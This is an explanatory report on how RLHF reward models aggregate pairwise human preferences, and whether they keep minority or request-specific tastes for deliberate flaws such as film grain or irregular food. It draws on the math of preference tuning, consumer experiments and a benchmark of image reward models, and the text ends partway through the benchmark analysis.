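# Do learned reward models capture human preferences for deliberate imperfection?

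## How reward models learn taste from comparisons

A reward model is a program that predicts which of two outputs people will prefer. Developers train it on many human choices between pairs of texts or pictures, then use its scores to adjust the systems that write and draw. The approach suits matters of taste because most people can say which of two poems is better, even though hardly any can write down the rule they used. Taste is also difficult to model because people sometimes want things that look like faults.

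A rater might have to choose between two photographs of the same street at dusk. One is sharp and smooth, and the other has heavy film grain that softens the outlines and speckles the sky. The rater will probably pick the clean picture. Some raters will pick the grainy one, though, and a few of those who chose the clean one would switch if they learned that the picture was meant for an album cover.

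Grain of this kind can be a deliberate imperfection, meaning a departure from conventional quality that the maker chose or the user asked for. A plain error is a departure that nobody chose or requested, such as blur from a shaking hand or a sixth finger on a generated portrait. Raters who see only the picture often have to guess which it is, because a photographer who chooses fast film can get much the same speckle as a cheap sensor produces in bad light. The wider term "valued flaw" covers any defect, chosen or accidental, that makes some people want the object more.

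A reward model can capture a taste for deliberate flaws in several ways. It can score a flaw highly when a user requests it, predict that people will like the flaw, or reflect the preferences of a minority who like it. A model can do one of these and fail at the others.

### From choices to a score

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a textbook account of it. The procedure starts with pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees one prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Some interfaces also let raters record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that developers still reduce such grades to a binary signal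 before they train the reward model, so a slight preference for the clean output is recorded the same way as a strong dislike of grain.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns these votes into scores. It gives every output a number r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 88%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. In a reward model for text, a language model with a small extra layer at the end takes in the prompt and output together and returns a single score.

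Training adjusts that network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each comparison it incurs a loss of

−ln P(chosen over rejected)

which is small when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability and large when it didn't. Suppose 100 raters compare the two photographs and 70 choose the clean one. With equal scores every vote costs 0.69. Widening the gap in favour of the clean picture makes the 70 votes cheaper and the 30 votes dearer, and the total stops falling when the predicted probability reaches exactly 70%. The gap is then ln(7/3), about 0.85. Each vote for the clean photograph now costs 0.36, each vote for the grainy one 1.20, and the average is 0.61.

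So far the minority is intact. Anyone who has the two scores can put them back into the formula and recover the 30%.

### What tuning does to a minority of thirty

In preference tuning, developers use the score to retrain a generator. They reward it for high-scoring outputs and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with, and a number β sets the weight of the penalty. If the training reaches its optimum, the result has a simple form:

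tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

For two photographs, the tuned odds therefore equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the starting model draws clean and grainy pictures equally often, then with β = 1 the multiplier is 7/3, and the tuned model draws them 70:30, matching the raters' votes. With β = 0.1, the same votes and scores give a multiplier of 7/3 raised to the tenth power, or odds of about 4,800 to 1.

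β has no meaning apart from the scale of the scores (doubling every score does the same as halving β), so neither value stands for any particular product. Strong settings are common all the same. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work through a gap of just 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, and find that the better-scored output becomes 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.1 corresponds to raters who split about 52.5 to 47.5. Without any penalty even that arithmetic drops out, and the optimal generator produces only the top-scored output, a case that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists under the name "preference collapse".

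Repeated tuning has a similar effect. Developers sometimes tune a model, then use the result as the starting point for another round. According to a derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds against a fixed reward have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same 4,800 to 1 ratio for the photographs. The equivalence applies only to the optimum. In the paper's experiments, repeated rounds achieved a higher true reward than a single round with a low β.

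The even starting split also helped the minority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the tuned model inherits the starting model's bias, so it can misrepresent people's preferences even when the reward model captures them exactly. If the starting model draws nine clean pictures for every grainy one, then at β = 1 only about 4.5% of the tuned model's pictures are grainy, though 30% of raters chose grain. To see how uneven real starting models are, they tested two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of responses, the starting model's relative probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences spread over the range between. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of this, since a longer text usually has a lower probability. Their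 fix replaces the usual penalty with one that favours varied output. It reduced the measured mismatch between generator and reward model by 29% on Llama and 41% on OPT, but most of it remained.

Matching the split in users' preferences isn't obviously desirable. Suppose 70% of users prefer a clean photograph and 30% prefer grain, and each gets one picture from a system that knows nothing about them. A generator that always draws the clean photograph pleases 70% of users. One that copies the 70:30 split pleases 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, because it gives grain to many people who dislike it and clean pictures to many who wanted grain. The case for keeping the grain rests on other situations, in which users pick from four pictures, come back a hundred times, or say what they want.

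### When the request reverses the taste

Suppose that 90% of the prompts in a set of comparisons are plain ("a street at dusk") and 10% ask for a lo-fi look. The clean photograph beats the grainy one 80% of the time under plain prompts, but only 10% of the time under lo-fi prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would have to give the same probability in both cases. Its best estimate would be that the clean picture wins 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1). That is badly wrong for users who asked for grain, since nine in ten of them prefer the grainy picture.

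A reward model that takes the prompt as input can avoid this mistake. In the formula as Lambert writes it, the score is for an output given a prompt, so the same clean photograph can score 1.39 higher than the alternative after a plain request and 2.20 lower after a lo-fi one. Such a model can represent preferences that reverse with the request while still using Bradley–Terry.

Whether a trained model takes enough account of the prompt has to be tested, and a single overall accuracy figure is a poor test. A model that ignores the prompt and always picks the clean picture matches 73% of all votes, while one that always picks the majority's choice for each kind of prompt matches 81%. On the lo-fi prompts alone, their accuracies are 10% and 90%.

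In practice, a reward model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so fitting the common cases can worsen its fit to rare ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews an extreme form of this. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, there are populations in which every rater prefers one response but the fitted model scores the other higher, because the shared parameters must also fit the remaining comparisons. Large networks are far more flexible, and the theorem establishes only that such cases exist. Even so, a taste that appears in only a tenth of the data has proportionally less influence on the parameters.

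### Pooling people who differ

The reward model's input includes the request, but much of what shapes a rater's choice is left out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these missing influences hidden context. The clearest example is the rater's identity. Developers usually pool the votes anonymously, so the training data don't show that the same thirty people keep choosing grain.

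Their main result is that a score learned from such a pool ranks outputs by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output from the same pool. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score free to take any value for each output.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, each output's average predicted win rate against the pool must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise a small change to its score would reduce the loss. Because the predicted average rises whenever the score rises, ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method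 that tunes the generator on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The first consequence for a minority taste is that the learned score doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. When asked to compare answers, most of them prefer the ones that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. Leaving it out is slightly convenient for the majority and a serious loss to the few who need the money, but every vote counts equally, so the learned score favours the omission. In the same way, seventy people who slightly prefer a clean sky outweigh thirty who would buy the picture for its grain.

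The second consequence is a pull towards the middle. Shirali and colleagues construct three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium length. The average reader gets more value from a long or a short summary than from a medium one. But the medium summary has the highest Borda count, because it loses badly in one group and wins modestly in the other two, and the size of a defeat doesn't count. If the choices were heavy grain, light grain and no grain, the same pattern of preferences would make light grain win. In their example, the medium summary beats each rival only 50.3% of the time, a score gap of about 0.013. At β = 0.001 and with even starting odds, tuning would turn that gap into odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favour of the medium summary.

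The ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives in the pool. In another of their examples, two groups favour different responses, and raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Using a Pew survey question that asked 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car, they found that a modest change in how often each answer appears as an alternative put a different answer at the top of the Borda ranking. So a grainy photograph's rank can change with how many other pictures of each kind someone happened to include.

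Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility (the value of an output to the average person) if disagreement is spread the same way over all outputs, like random noise. Valued flaws seem to fit that condition poorly, since raters who more or less agree about the clean photograph may disagree widely about the grainy one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that gives full weight to the intensity of preferences may let the people with the most extreme ones determine the result.

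The Borda rule causes only part of the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted score as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user, and measure how much average utility real users can lose when a generator serves that user instead of them. In the worst case, any method that uses one comparison per person loses some utility, because the comparisons don't carry enough information. When raters' choices closely follow their preferences and there is no drift penalty, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the best that any such method can guarantee. By that measure, roughly half of the problem comes from collecting so little information from each person.

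### Four places where a taste can be lost

A preference for grain can disappear at four points between the rater and the finished picture: when developers choose the raters and what to show them, when they discard comparisons, when they reduce preferences to a single score, and when they optimise against that score.

Raters are seldom a sample of the system's future users. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular language models, but does not settle how working conditions affect their judgements. Midjourney and most other image services show users several pictures for each request and use their selections to tune the models. In both settings, the winner is only the best of the options shown. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training, or a close relative. If that model almost never produces a grainy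 photograph, raters almost never judge one, and the reward model's score for grain is a guess based on other material.

Some votes are discarded before training. Lambert describes a typical contract for comparison data, delivered over about six weeks, in which the buyer expects to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Rejecting careless work is reasonable, but a rater who picks the grainy picture when nine colleagues picked the clean one may be careless or may like grain, and the vote looks the same either way. HPSv3, a reward model for images, was trained on filtered comparisons. A blunter method is to keep only the majority verdict on each pair, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do on purpose, treating the rest as noise. This turns our 70:30 split into a unanimous vote for the clean photograph. The loss for that pair then has no minimum at any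 finite gap, so the clean picture's lead keeps growing until something else, such as the end of training, stops it.

The single score also hides how preferences differ between people. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his book, Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface on the rater's screen. A lead of 0.85 for the clean photograph could come from a population in which seventy people always choose it and thirty always choose the grain, or from one in which each of the hundred people chooses it seven times in ten. Only the first population contains a minority taste. Telling the two apart requires at least two comparisons from the same person, with a record of who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that keeps a spread of scores for each output. It can flag pictures that draw inconsistent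 votes, but because it learns from the same anonymous votes, it can't tell a divided population from a wavering one.

Optimisation can remove the taste even if it survived every earlier stage. This loss is the easiest to undo, because a developer can raise β or change the penalty without collecting new votes, but no value of β will restore a preference that raters never had the chance to express. The two failures look the same from the outside because the generator doesn't draw grain in either case. To tell them apart, someone has to give the reward model the two photographs, with and without the request for grain, and then count how often the tuned generator draws each kind.

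## Consumer experiments on flaws that people value

A tester needs to know when people want a flaw before judging how a reward model scores the two photographs. Marketing researchers have studied this with chocolate, drawings, soap and fruit. Their experiments can hold an object fixed and change only what people know about it, which ordinary comparison data rarely allow. For example, if people value the same drawing more when they learn a different history for it, the picture itself can't explain the increase.

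For *Made by Mistake*, Reich, Kupor and Smith (2018) ran a field study and six experiments and analysed eBay auction prices. They concluded that consumers prefer a product made by mistake to an otherwise identical one made on purpose.

### The same mark, by accident or on purpose

In one experiment, participants chose between a new type of chocolate and some extra money. According to SmartCompany, an Australian business news site, one group read that the maker had deliberately roasted the beans longer than usual, and the other read that this was an accident. More people in the accident group took the chocolate. Science Says' *Products ‘made by mistake’ sell more*, a newsletter's summary of the research, reports a 26% difference for a chocolate bar whose flavour was enriched by accident. It also mentions a field experiment in which 144 passers-by at a train station evaluated a newly formulated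 chocolate.

Experiments with a lasagne and a song had results in the same direction. People were 10.3% more likely to say they would order the lasagne if the cook had put the odd ingredient in the sauce by mistake, and 18.8% more likely to buy the song if its extra sound was unplanned.

All of these mistakes could be seen as happy accidents that improved the product, so the researchers also tested one that made it worse. Participants saw a drawing of a face with an ink mark on the cheek. Improbable Research's *Improbable products (with mistakes) increase product preferences (research study)* (2017) quotes the two versions of the story, one in which the artist accidentally dropped his pen while drawing the face and one in which he decided to add the mark. OUPblog's *The value of mistakes*, the researchers' own summary for general readers, describes the mark as a blemish that reduced the drawing's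 aesthetic quality. People were still more likely to buy the drawing, and willing to pay more for it, when told the mark was accidental. Science Says reports differences of 27.3% in the likelihood of buying and 71.8% in the price.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact percentages. The percentages come from the newsletter, which doesn't give the scores or prices behind them, and its details differ from those in other accounts. Its example of the wrong spice in the lasagne is nutmeg, while Improbable Research mentions cinnamon, and its example of what marked the artwork is a fingerprint, while the other accounts mention a pen.

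The difference reported in the drawing experiment is between two groups who both saw a marked face, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose that face over a clean one. Suppose people would pay $30 for the clean drawing, $17 for the accidentally marked one and $10 for the deliberately marked one. They would pay 70% more for the accidental mark than for the deliberate one, even though both marks lowered the price. SmartCompany nevertheless introduces the research as showing a preference for mistakes over "identical, mistake-free products", and Science Says reports that people pay more for products with mistakes.

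People valued the deliberate mark less than the unintended one. A photographer who adds grain, or a user who asks for it, is like the artist who marked the cheek on purpose. *Made by Mistake* is therefore evidence that people can value unintended flaws, but it doesn't support the idea that people generally love flaws that somebody chose.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that people dislike deliberate flaws. A mark on a cheek has no obvious purpose, so a buyer who learns that the artist chose to put it there may think less of the artist's judgement. Film grain, by contrast, belongs to a style that many viewers recognise. A fair test of deliberate imperfection would need to compare a clean version with one whose flaw people can see a reason for.

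### Why an accident might add value

The proposed explanation starts with the intentionality bias, people's tendency to assume that others do what they intend to do. Because of this bias, an object made by mistake seems less likely to exist than a planned one. That makes it seem unique, and people want unique things when they buy for pleasure.

The researchers tested several of these steps by trying to make the effect disappear. One experiment used a hip-hop song in which listeners could hear the producer breathing. SmartCompany reports that people were more interested in buying the song when they thought the sound was accidental. Another group was told that the breath was accidental but that this kind of mistake wasn't unique to the song, and their interest didn't rise. This suggests that the effect doesn't come merely from liking accidents or admiring a producer who admits to one.

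Ordinary scarcity doesn't seem to explain the effect, which, according to Science Says, held whether the maker produced 100 copies or 10,000. The song result probably differs because a single accident can affect a large batch, while breaths on many songs are separate accidents. If so, people value an unusual event in the object's history, and the number of copies matters little.

The effect also disappeared when the manufacturer was new in business. Beginners often make mistakes, so a beginner's mistake isn't improbable. This result counts against the alternative explanation that people buy the flawed product out of sympathy for its maker, because sympathy would presumably help a beginner at least as much as an established firm.

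*The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966) reports a much older experiment in which people's reaction to a blunder also depended on who made it. According to MEL Magazine, 48 male college students listened to tapes of contestants auditioning for a quiz show. A superior contestant answered 92% of the questions correctly and a mediocre one 30%, and in some versions the contestant then spilled coffee over a new suit. The spill made listeners like the superior contestant more and the mediocre one less.

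Averaged over the two contestants, the coffee spill had no significant effect on how much listeners liked them, although it made a difference for each one. The interaction between ability and blunder was statistically significant (F = 10.33, p < 0.01), but the sample was small. The reported degrees of freedom fit a design in which each student judged one tape, which leaves about twelve listeners for each version. The experiment also measured liking for a person, so it is at best a parallel to the results on products.

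The last step in the explanation, the wish for unique things, depends on what the product is for. *Celebrate your mistakes and increase your profit!*, a post on the marketing blog New Neuromarketing, describes a test with two kinds of soap. People showed a stronger preference for bubble soap when someone had made it by mistake, but mistakes did not have this effect for liquid soap. The two soaps are physically similar, and the main difference is that people buy bubble soap for fun and liquid soap to wash their hands. OUPblog also asks whether anyone would find a heart monitor more appealing for being the result of a mistake.

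Every mistake in these experiments was mild. New Neuromarketing notes that the researchers didn't test errors with serious consequences, and Science Says notes that they didn't test products that smell bad or don't work. A mistake must stop adding value at some degree of damage, but the experiments don't show where.

Later work extended the finding from mistakes to things that nobody set out to make. In *Unintentional Inception*, Fulmer and Reich (2023) ran six studies with 1,965 participants and found that people pay a premium for unintentional creations over identical intentional ones. They explain the premium differently, arguing that an unintended creation makes people think about how easily it might never have existed, which makes it seem a product of fate. Uniqueness and fate could both contribute, since both start from the thought that the creation was unlikely. The evidence for the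 premium seems stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it.

These studies aren't independent replications. Taly Reich is an author of both *Made by Mistake* and *Unintentional Inception*, and of a further 2023 paper with Fulmer about resources that people discover unintentionally (Reich, 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*). Repeated success with new materials is some evidence, but it doesn't rule out habits of design or analysis that carry over from one study to the next.

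### What an auction price measures

The eBay data have a different strength because the buyers were spending their own money and no experimenter had given them a story to read. Reich and colleagues looked at 3,114 photographs that one seller sold over three months in 2016. Artistic photographs sold for more when they contained mistakes, such as fingers in the frame or blur.

Some of these flaws, such as a finger across the corner of a picture, are almost certainly accidents, and a buyer can see that without a caption. Blur is harder to judge because photographers also use it on purpose. So a model that sees only pixels could learn to recognise a few kinds of accident, but it could not distinguish accidental marks from deliberate ones in the drawing experiment, where the two were identical.

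Keeping to one seller removes differences in reputation and presentation between sellers, but it doesn't make the flawed photographs comparable with the others, because nobody assigned the flaws at random. A seller will probably throw away a dull picture with a thumb in it but list a striking picture with the same flaw. The flawed photographs that reached the auction may therefore have been better in other respects, which would explain some of their higher price.

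Auction prices can also reflect the tastes of a small minority. The winner of an eBay auction pays roughly the second-highest bidder's limit, so two enthusiasts are enough to set a high price. Suppose 100 people look at a sharp photograph and a blurred one. Ninety-five would pay $8 for the sharp one and $2 for the blurred one, while the other five would pay $5 for the sharp one and $20 for the blurred one. At auction, the blurred photograph sells for about $20 and the sharp one for about $8. If the same people vote on the pair, the sharp photograph wins by 95 to 5, and a Bradley–Terry model scores it 2.9 higher.

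Both results would be accurate, because the auction price reflects how strongly people want the picture and pooled votes don't. The eBay premium could therefore exist even if a large majority find blurred photographs worse. Auction data is useful for finding minority tastes but poor for predicting what an ordinary rater will choose.

### Irregular cookies and irregular oranges

Some food companies make irregular products on purpose. Domino's staff shape the dough for its Artisan Pizza into uneven rectangles, and Kraft engineers spent two years designing turkey slices that look as if a butcher had cut them by hand. Meanwhile, farmers, shops and households throw away large amounts of edible fruit and vegetables because they are blemished or misshapen.

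Marketing researchers tested this contrast at the sampling counter of a supermarket in the Pacific Northwest. They offered each shopper a regular and an irregular version of the same food and discreetly noted the choice. Of the 53 shoppers who chose between peanut butter cookies, 38 (72%) took the irregular one. Of the 50 who chose between mandarin oranges, 7 (14%) did.

The cookies came from two brands and differed in shape and texture, while the oranges differed mainly in colour. For the next experiment, the researchers therefore had a photographer take pictures of food boxes and digitally alter how uniform the contents looked. Some of the 289 students saw boxes of apples and potatoes, and others saw applesauce and fries. Each student named the most they would pay for each box, up to $10. A student whose entry was selected would receive the food only if their bid was above a randomly drawn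 price, which gave students a reason to state their true limit.

For applesauce and fries, people would pay about 10% more for the irregular box than the regular one ($4.67 against $4.23). For apples and potatoes, they would pay about 43% less ($3.10 against $5.44). Averaged over both kinds of food, they would pay $3.89 for the irregular boxes and $4.84 for the regular ones. An analyst who saw only those averages would conclude that irregularity lowers a box's value by 95 cents, even though it raises the value for applesauce and fries.

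The researchers propose that people read irregularity as a sign of how much human care something received. People may take a lumpy apple as a sign of neglect on the farm, but uneven fries as a sign that they were made in a kitchen rather than a factory. To test this, the researchers showed 188 people either two potatoes or two portions of fries, one regular and one irregular, and asked which had received more human care. On a scale from 1 (definitely the regular one) to 7 (definitely the irregular one), the average was 2.70 for potatoes and 3.88 for fries.

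These figures support only part of the explanation. The middle of the scale is 4, so people saw the irregular potato as neglected but thought the two portions of fries had received about equal care. A similar experiment with 206 people showed a similar pattern, with averages of 2.95 for unprocessed and 4.11 for processed food. Yet people leaned towards the irregular fries, with an average preference of 4.63 on the same kind of scale, compared with 2.03 for the irregular potato. Part of the reason may be that the irregular fries looked more artisanal, averaging 4.51 on that measure. In the researchers' statistical analysis, perceived care and artisanal appearance both contributed to the difference between the foods, but care explained more of it.

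Uniqueness, which is central to the explanation for the dropped pen, played no detectable part. Irregular fries seemed no more unique relative to regular fries than an irregular potato did relative to a regular one. A flaw can evidently add value for different reasons, and a result about accidents in art doesn't apply to the shape of a cookie.

Two further experiments changed the description of how the irregular food came about. The pictures stayed the same, and the description of the regular version didn't mention care. Each experiment had 300 participants, about 50 per combination of food and description.

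| Experiment | Description of the irregular version | Chose the irregular fries | Chose the irregular potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care by a person or a machine | No mention of care | 78% | 8% |
| Care by a person or a machine | Careful work by a person | 84% | 52% |
| Care by a person or a machine | Careful work by a machine | 56% | 6% |
| Care or carelessness by a person | No mention of care | 59% | 20% |
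| Care or carelessness by a person | Careful work by a person | 78% | 33% |
| Care or carelessness by a person | Careless work by a person | 18% | 2% |

Human care raised the share of people who chose the irregular potato from 8% to 52% in the first experiment, but in the second the rise from 20% to 33% was too small to distinguish from chance. The share who chose irregular fries with no mention of care also differed, at 78% in one experiment and 59% in the other. With groups of this size, the percentages are approximate. Carelessness cut the share who chose the irregular fries from 59% to 18%, which is much too large a drop to be noise.

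This seems to conflict with the drawing result, because carelessness ruined the appeal of the fries, while a dropped pen made the marked face more attractive. One possible explanation is that a skilled artist who drops a pen once has had an accident, whereas a cook who works carelessly at every step is doing the job badly. Careless cooking may also make people worry about what else went wrong. In addition, the researchers compared the irregular fries with a regular portion, but compared the accidental mark with a deliberate one. If they had also offered a clean drawing, the dropped pen might have looked less like an advantage. This last possibility matters most for reward models, because pairwise comparisons very often compare a flawed version with a clean one.

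Labels can also override the impression that a flaw gives. In an experiment with 186 people, the average preference for chunky applesauce over smooth fell from 4.50 to 2.68 when the smooth applesauce had a sign saying "made with care". A "grown with care" sign beside a misshapen apple raised its average from 1.81 to 2.56, but people still preferred the regular apple on average. Other researchers have found that people rate products more favourably when sellers describe them as handmade, and that even the label "ugly" can help misshapen produce.

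The machine result bears most directly on deliberate imperfection. When people learned that a machine had done the careful work, the share choosing the irregular fries fell from 78% to 56%. With about 50 people, 56% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Kraft's engineers designed its turkey slices to be irregular. That irregularity may help sales while shoppers believe the slices were cut by hand, but lose much of its advantage once they learn it was engineered.

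All the foods in these experiments had minor, harmless irregularities. The researchers expect that wormholes or bruises would put people off processed food too, so preference may rise with slight irregularity and then fall. A reward model that learned that more irregular cookies are always better would eventually favor badly broken ones.

### Wear and material flaws

Time and ownership also affect how people see a flaw. Design researchers have collected many examples of flaws on the surfaces of ordinary products. Wood varies from piece to piece, and buyers like it for that. Moulding can leave swirls and lines in plastic, and a potter's hands leave small differences between cups. Copper turns green, boots take the shape of their owner's feet, and almost everything gets scratched.

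Whether people welcome wear can depend on the object and where it is. A sagging sofa at home may remind its owner of good evenings, while a worn train seat suggests poor maintenance. Scratches on a guitar can look like a history of use, but on a phone they usually look like damage. People also tend to accept a slow change that begins well after purchase more easily than a sudden dent in the first week. Some design researchers argue that makers can't fake ageing. They say factory-distressed jeans can look and feel authentic and still seem wrong because the owner didn't wear them in.

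Most of this is argument from examples and earlier literature, which identifies circumstances that might matter but doesn't measure how much each one does. A classroom exercise in Turkey adds a little direct evidence. Eleven graduate design students and their instructors sorted about 100 pictures of products by whether the surface was uniform and whether the overall impression was good. They agreed fairly easily on uniformity but argued a great deal about the impression, mainly because they had different ideas of which materials suited which products.

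The group decided the final positions by majority, sometimes with a minority still disagreeing. The finished chart doesn't show that disagreement, but it does suggest that recognising a flaw and valuing it are separate tasks, and that people agree much more about the first. A model could detect scratches, grain or blur very well and still predict poorly whether anyone wants them.

### Putting history and purpose into the data

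The second fries experiment shows how a reward model can mispredict preferences when the history is missing. The share of people choosing the same irregular fries was 78%, 59% or 18%, depending on which of three descriptions they were given. If developers collected equally many votes under each description but kept only the pictures and the votes, a model's best prediction would be the average, about 51%. That is close to indifference, even though people strongly favoured the irregular fries after one description and strongly rejected them after another.

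As with the lo-fi request, a reward model can represent all three results if the prompt includes the description. The data therefore have to include what the rater knew, and the model has to receive that information when it scores new outputs.

The category is often easier to identify than the purpose, because a model can distinguish an orange from a cookie in a picture. If the training data include enough choices about both, the model can learn that irregularity hurts oranges and helps cookies. But soap for play and soap for washing can look alike, and a grainy portrait is the same picture whether it is for an album cover or a passport. If the prompt gives only the subject, the model has to guess the user's purpose.

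A side-by-side comparison of the two marked drawings can't measure the effect of the dropped pen, because the drawings are identical. Developers could instead show two groups of raters the marked face beside a clean one, telling one group that the mark was an accident and the other that the artist chose it. Suppose the marked face won 40% of the votes in the accident group and 25% in the other. The score gap between the two faces would then differ by 0.69 between the groups, with the accident story favoring the marked face, even though the clean face won in both. The test would also show whether raters prefer the marked face to the clean one.

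Seven of the 50 shoppers took the irregular orange, but each shopper made only one choice, so the result can't show whether those seven consistently prefer odd-looking fruit or just reached for the nearer orange.

Raters may also imagine a false history for generated pictures. Someone who sees heavy grain in an unlabelled picture may think it came from a real camera and an old roll of film, while a user who has just typed a request knows that a machine produced it. The fries lost much of their appeal when people learned about the machine, though people may not react to pictures as they do to food. Before collecting votes, developers should therefore tell raters as much about where the pictures came from as users will know.

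## Image reward models and requests for flawed pictures

The irregular fries needed a description because the picture alone didn't show how they were made. An explicit request for a flaw is an easier case. If a user types "a blurry, badly lit street", a reward model that takes the prompt as input doesn't have to infer from the image whether the blur is intended.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models take account of requests for flawed pictures in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied anti-aesthetic images, meaning pictures made on request to break conventions of beauty or technical quality. Such pictures may have blur, clashing colours, odd proportions or a gloomy mood, but the term excludes errors that nobody asked for. They argue that tuning image generators towards one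 general taste makes them override these requests, and that reward models penalise the pictures users asked for.

### The models and the people who voted

All six reward models in the study learned from pairwise comparisons, but different kinds of people made the comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of image generators made about 584,000 comparisons for PickScore and 25,000 for the original Human Preference Score (HPS). For ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2, recruited annotators compared between 137,000 and 918,000 pairs per model. HPSv3, the newest model in the HPS series, learned from a mixture of comparisons, most of them by annotators.

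Five of the six reward models start from CLIP or BLIP, older networks trained to match pictures with captions. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a larger model that handles text and images, and is the best of the six at predicting ordinary choices. On Ma and colleagues' own test set, it matches 76.9% of the human verdicts, compared with 65.6% for PickScore, 58.6% for ImageReward and 48.6% for a version of CLIP with no preference training.

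### Asking for what raters call bad

Guo and colleagues began with 300 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They took the flaws from VisionReward, another reward model, which scores qualities such as lighting, colour and detail separately. Its guidelines for raters describe what a bad result looks like on each quality. Guo and colleagues chose 12 of these qualities, drew two to four at random for each caption, and had a language model rewrite the caption to ask for bad results on those qualities. The language model could add other flaws that fitted with them.

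Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models give the higher score to the picture that better fits a request for flaws. In one example, a caption about a tall building with sunlit windows was rewritten to ask for a blurry, distorted picture with poor lighting, no background detail and plenty of noise. An image generator drew one picture from each version of the caption. Given the rewritten version as the prompt, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 11.56 and the blurry one 0.17.

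Guo and colleagues had a language model judge which picture fitted the flawed prompt better, treated its judgements as the right answers, and removed the ties. They also compared its judgements with human ones and found a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to trust the general pattern, though not every small difference between models.

| Model | Whose preferences trained it | Accuracy | AUROC |
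|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Mostly annotators | 0.381 | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| MPS | Annotators | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| HPS | Users | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| PickScore | Users | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5-Chat | General model, used as an LLM judge | 0.853 | – |
| CLIP-L | Nobody's | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| BLIP-L | Nobody's | 0.965 | 0.888 |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picked the right picture. AUROC also depends on the size of the score gap. Here it is the probability that the flawed picture's score minus the plain picture's is higher in a randomly chosen pair where the flawed picture is the right answer than in one where the plain picture is. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the score gap is no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

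The two models trained on users' votes were more accurate than all four trained mainly on annotators' votes, possibly because users who wrote the prompts knew what they were for, while annotators were judging strangers' requests. But on AUROC, ImageReward, one of the annotator-trained models, almost equals PickScore and beats HPS. Six models that differ in many other ways are also too few to establish whether the source of the votes explains the difference in accuracy.

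### What chance means here

Guo and colleagues correctly describe HPSv3's accuracy of 38.1% as worse than random guessing, since a coin flip gets half the pairs right on average, whatever the mix of answers. The high accuracies are harder to interpret because the flawed picture was nearly always the right answer.

The size of this imbalance follows from a third measure in the same results, the F1 score. If T is the share of all pairs in which a model correctly picked the flawed picture, and E is the share it got wrong, then

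F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

CLIP-L has an F1 of 0.954 and an error share of 0.087, which gives a T of about 0.90. Allowing for rounding, the flawed picture must therefore have been right in at least 89% of pairs. ImageReward's F1 of 0.854 gives a T of about 0.70. The rest of its accuracy, six or seven points, comes from pairs in which it correctly picked the plain picture, so the flawed one can't have been right in more than about 94%. (BLIP-L's F1 of 0.972 is incompatible with this range, so either that figure or its accuracy may contain a mistake.)

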